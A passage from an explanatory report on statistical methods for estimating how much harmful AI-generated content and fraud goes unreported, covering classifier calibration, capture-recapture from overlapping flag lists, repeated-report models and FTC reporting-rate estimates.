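The choice can matter more than the sample size. In the example above, 80% of flagged posts and 0.2% of unflagged posts were harmful AI-generated content. Suppose users flag 4,000 of the next month's 1,000,000 posts. If the calibration curve is stable, those percentages still apply, and the estimate is 80% of 4,000 plus 0.2% of 996,000, or about 5,200 harmful AI-generated posts.

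If densities are stable, users still flag 44% of harmful AI-generated posts and 0.04% of the rest, so it would take about 8,100 harmful posts to produce 4,000 flags. But if a news scare has made people twice as likely to flag any post, the same 4,000 flags would mean the true number is still 3,600.

New AI generators break the assumption of stable densities, as the detectors' falling sensitivity on images from X showed. Suppose the number of harmful AI-generated posts doubles to 7,200, while better fakes halve the chance that users flag each one. Users again flag 1,600 of them, along with 400 other posts, so both methods still give 3,600. The calibration curve has shifted too, since 0.56% of unflagged posts are now harmful instead of 0.2%. A new sample of 10,000 unflagged posts would reveal this shift because it would contain about 56 harmful posts instead of 20.

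Wu and Resnick suggest choosing the assumption based on the direction of causation. Whether a picture is AI-generated affects its features, which determine its score, so stable densities are the natural choice as long as the generators stay the same. A comment's words determine whether readers judge it toxic, so a stable calibration curve is often more plausible for toxicity, though not guaranteed.

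A strong classifier also reduces the error caused by wrongly assuming that the calibration curve is stable. In a simulation with a true rate of 60%, the estimate was 53% with a strong classifier and 24% with a weak one.

They also applied both assumptions to comments on news stories in 2022. Crowdworkers had labelled about 1,150 comments from each of Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, from August 2021. Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, scored the comments from every later week. The gap between the two sets of estimates was much larger than the sampling error. Towards the end of the year, the two assumptions led to opposite rankings of Twitter and Reddit by toxicity.

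In May 2022 the classifier changed and began giving many comments much lower scores. The estimates based on stable densities fell sharply. The estimates based on a stable calibration curve barely changed, because the researchers had run the old labelled comments through the new version and fitted a new curve. The comments are unlikely to have changed abruptly when the classifier did, so the second set of estimates is more believable. Anyone who tracks AI-generated content with a commercial detector should keep the labelled items as well as their scores, so that they can rescore the items when the detector changes.

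Pinterest avoids relying on an old sample by refreshing its calibration from the content it labels every day, as Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe. The system sorts content into groups by score and uses the labels to estimate the prevalence in each group. For any set of users, it then calculates

prevalence = sum over groups of (share of views in the group × prevalence in the group)

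The view shares come from complete logs, so each new estimate needs no extra labels. Pinterest uses this method to measure about 250 groups of users a day in product experiments. The content types in the study include AI-generated content. In about 300 checks against direct labelling by a language model, the method's 95% interval contained the estimate from the labels 92% of the time.

The checks can't reveal mistakes that the language model makes in both places. The two methods also gave noticeably different results in individual experiments. After Pinterest filtered one type of content more strictly, direct labelling showed a 19% fall in its prevalence, while the calibrated scores showed a 27% fall. Xu and colleagues also warn that a single calibration can be wrong for particular subjects, since the same score may mean a different chance of AI generation in art than in home decor. Averages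 over the whole site can hide such errors, but they could distort a study of only AI-generated health videos or political images.

### Estimating the total from two overlapping lists

Capture–recapture needs no random sample. Biologists catch and tag some animals, release them, and later see how many of a second catch have tags. With two lists of flagged posts, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of posts on both. Suppose Community Notes contributors flag 600 misleading AI-generated posts, fact-checkers flag 400, and 60 posts are on both lists. Contributors caught 60 of the fact-checkers' 400, or 15%. If they also caught 15% of all such posts, the total is 600 / 0.15 = 4,000.

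Estimating a total from the overlap between two lists assumes that the lists are independent and that every item is equally likely to be caught, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. Flagged posts rarely meet these conditions. Suppose there are 10,000 misleading posts, of which 1,000 are viral. Contributors flag half of the viral posts and 1% of the others, while fact-checkers flag 40% and 1%. The lists contain 590 and 490 posts, with about 201 in common, so multiplying the list sizes and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of about 1,440. The estimate is too low because both groups flag mostly viral posts, so their lists overlap more than they would if every post were equally likely to be flagged.

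If the two groups tend to flag different kinds of posts, the estimate is too high. Suppose half of the 10,000 posts are pictures and half are text. Contributors flag 10% of the pictures and 2% of the text posts, and fact-checkers do the reverse. Each list has 600 posts, but only 20 are on both, and the formula gives 18,000.

Researchers have run into both problems outside social media. An early estimate of the size of the web relied on the overlap between search engines, which tended to find the same pages. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) reports that a later analysis, which allowed for some pages being easier to find than others, gave about 2.5 times the original figure. The opposite problem arises when someone counts citations by searching separately for labels and for names. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*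 (2026) points out that writers tend to use one or the other, so the overlap is small and the estimated total is too high.

Estimates based on Community Notes depend heavily on which second list the notes are compared with. Displayed notes covered 20.5% of the X posts that AFP had fact-checked, but only 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false after users asked about them. If notes catch 20.5% of all misleading posts, there are about five misleading posts for every one with a displayed note. If they catch 7.0%, there are about 14.

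Splitting the posts by views only partly helps. In the viral example, the formula works well for the 1,000 viral posts, where the overlap is about 200. For the other 9,000, each list has 90 posts and the expected overlap is about one. An overlap of one gives an estimate of 8,100, two gives 4,050, and zero gives no estimate. The method therefore has the least data on the posts that flags miss most often. The estimated total will also be too high if the two groups flag different uploads of the same video and researchers fail to match them, because the overlap will be too small.

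### Using repeated reports of the same offender

The closest application to online harms is *A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets* (Pihur, 2022), from Snap, the company behind Snapchat. It uses repeated reports of the same offender in place of a second list. If nearly every offender in the data has just one report, many others probably have none, whereas several reports per offender suggest that reporting is common and few offenders escape it.

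Suppose, as a simplified example, that every offender contacts exactly two people, who decide independently whether to report. The platform has 1,800 offenders with one report and 100 with two. If each person has a 10% chance of reporting, 18% of offenders would get one report and 1% would get two, which matches these counts if there are 10,000 offenders in total. The remaining 81%, or 8,100 offenders, would be missing from the reports.

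Snap doesn't know how many people each offender contacts. Pihur assumes that these counts follow a power law, in which most offenders reach very few people and a few reach a great many, and estimates its shape and the reporting probability together. In simulations, the estimates were close to the true values when the reporting probability was well above 1%, and much noisier at 1%. But the simulated data followed the model's assumptions, and the paper gives no estimates for Snapchat itself.

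The estimated number of offenders can change considerably with the assumed number of contacts. If every offender in the simplified example contacted three people instead of two, the same reports would imply about 12,700 offenders. The only visible difference would be that about two offenders would have three reports each.

For public posts, a platform could avoid this assumption because it knows how many people saw each post. It would still have to account for some fakes being much more convincing than others. A crude fake may get dozens of reports and a good one none, however many people see it. In a model with a single reporting probability, repeated reports of crude fakes would push the estimate of that probability too high, leading the platform to underestimate the number of good fakes. People in the same group chat may also encourage each other to report, which has a similar effect.

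### Dividing reports by a reporting rate

If 5% of victims report what happened to them, 100 reports suggest about 2,000 victims. But a small error in a low reporting rate changes this estimate a lot. If the 5% comes from a survey in which ten of 200 victims had reported, the 95% interval for the rate is about 2.4% to 9%, and the number of victims could be from about 1,100 to 4,100.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses this approach to estimate losses from fraud. Surveys had found that only 4.8% of victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, but most of those victims had lost small sums. In *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025*, the FTC (2025) therefore used rates from another study, which checked companies' customer records in nine fraud cases to see who had complained. On average, 2.0% of customers had complained in cases where the average loss was under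 $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher.

None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, yet losses of that size made up 93% of the money that people reported losing in 2024. The FTC made two calculations:

| Size of loss | Reported losses | Rate in the high estimate | Rate in the low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | 6.7% | 6.7% |
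| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | 6.7% | 100% |
| Estimated total | | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

The high estimate is more than six times the low one, and the whole difference comes from the one group whose reporting rate the FTC hasn't measured. The range therefore reflects different assumptions and isn't a confidence interval. The low estimate is very cautious, since it assumes that every victim of a large fraud reports it. Losses could also exceed the high estimate, because victims who lost their savings might be too ashamed to report, which would put their reporting rate below 6.7%. Dividing all $12.8 billion of reported losses by the surveys' 4.8% reporting rate would give $267 billion.

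People can easily quote only the upper end of estimates like these. In *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to a congressional committee, the FTC said that the cost for 2024 "could be as high as $195.9 billion" and didn't mention the lower estimate of $31.3 billion. The range hasn't narrowed since. For people aged 60 and over, who reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, the FTC's latest estimate is between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026).

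Scaling up the total to allow for unreported losses doesn't correct the share attributed to AI either. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates that losses in 2025 were more than seven times what people reported to the FBI, and that AI-enabled fraud accounted for $6.3 billion. The advocacy group's estimate for cryptocurrency fraud is also about seven times the reported losses, which suggests that it multiplied the reported losses from different kinds of fraud by the same factor. If so, AI-enabled fraud makes up the same share of the estimate as of the reports. Losses reported by victims who never realised that the voice on the phone was a clone are still counted as other kinds of fraud.

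To correct the AI share, researchers would need separate reporting rates for AI-enabled and other fraud. Surveys can't easily measure these rates, because victims may not know whether the scammer used AI. The matching study's method is better suited to this. Investigators who seize a scammer's records could see which victims the scammer had targeted with AI tools, then check how many victims in each group had complained.

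The US government has no settled definition of scams. Its audit office, the GAO, recommended a common definition and a government-wide estimate, but the FBI disagreed with both recommendations.

### What platforms would have to provide

| Method | Data needed from platforms |
|---|---|
| Two-part sampling | All flagged posts, including removed ones, and a random sample of the rest |
| Calibration | Scores or flag counts for all posts, notice of changes to the classifier, and new random samples to label |
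| Capture–recapture | Post identifiers that match across lists, view counts, and the time of each flag |
| Repeated reports | The number of reports and viewers for each post, including posts with no reports |
| Reporting rate | Report logs to check against survey answers, with participants' consent |

Any exposure-weighted estimate also requires view counts. Timestamps show whether one flag could have prompted another, for instance when a fact-checker finds a post through its Community Note. They also help researchers account for flags that have yet to arrive.

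Of the six platforms in the SIMODS audit, X publishes detailed records of its notes and LinkedIn supplied a random sample of posts, but neither provided both. Researchers could still start with existing data. Science Feedback's sample from X contained about 162 misinformation posts, and X's public files show which posts have notes. If 16 of the 162 had a displayed note, notes would cover about 10% of views of misinformation in that pool, with an interval of roughly 6% to 16%. Only about seven of the posts were AI-generated, so a useful estimate of k would require a much larger random sample from X.
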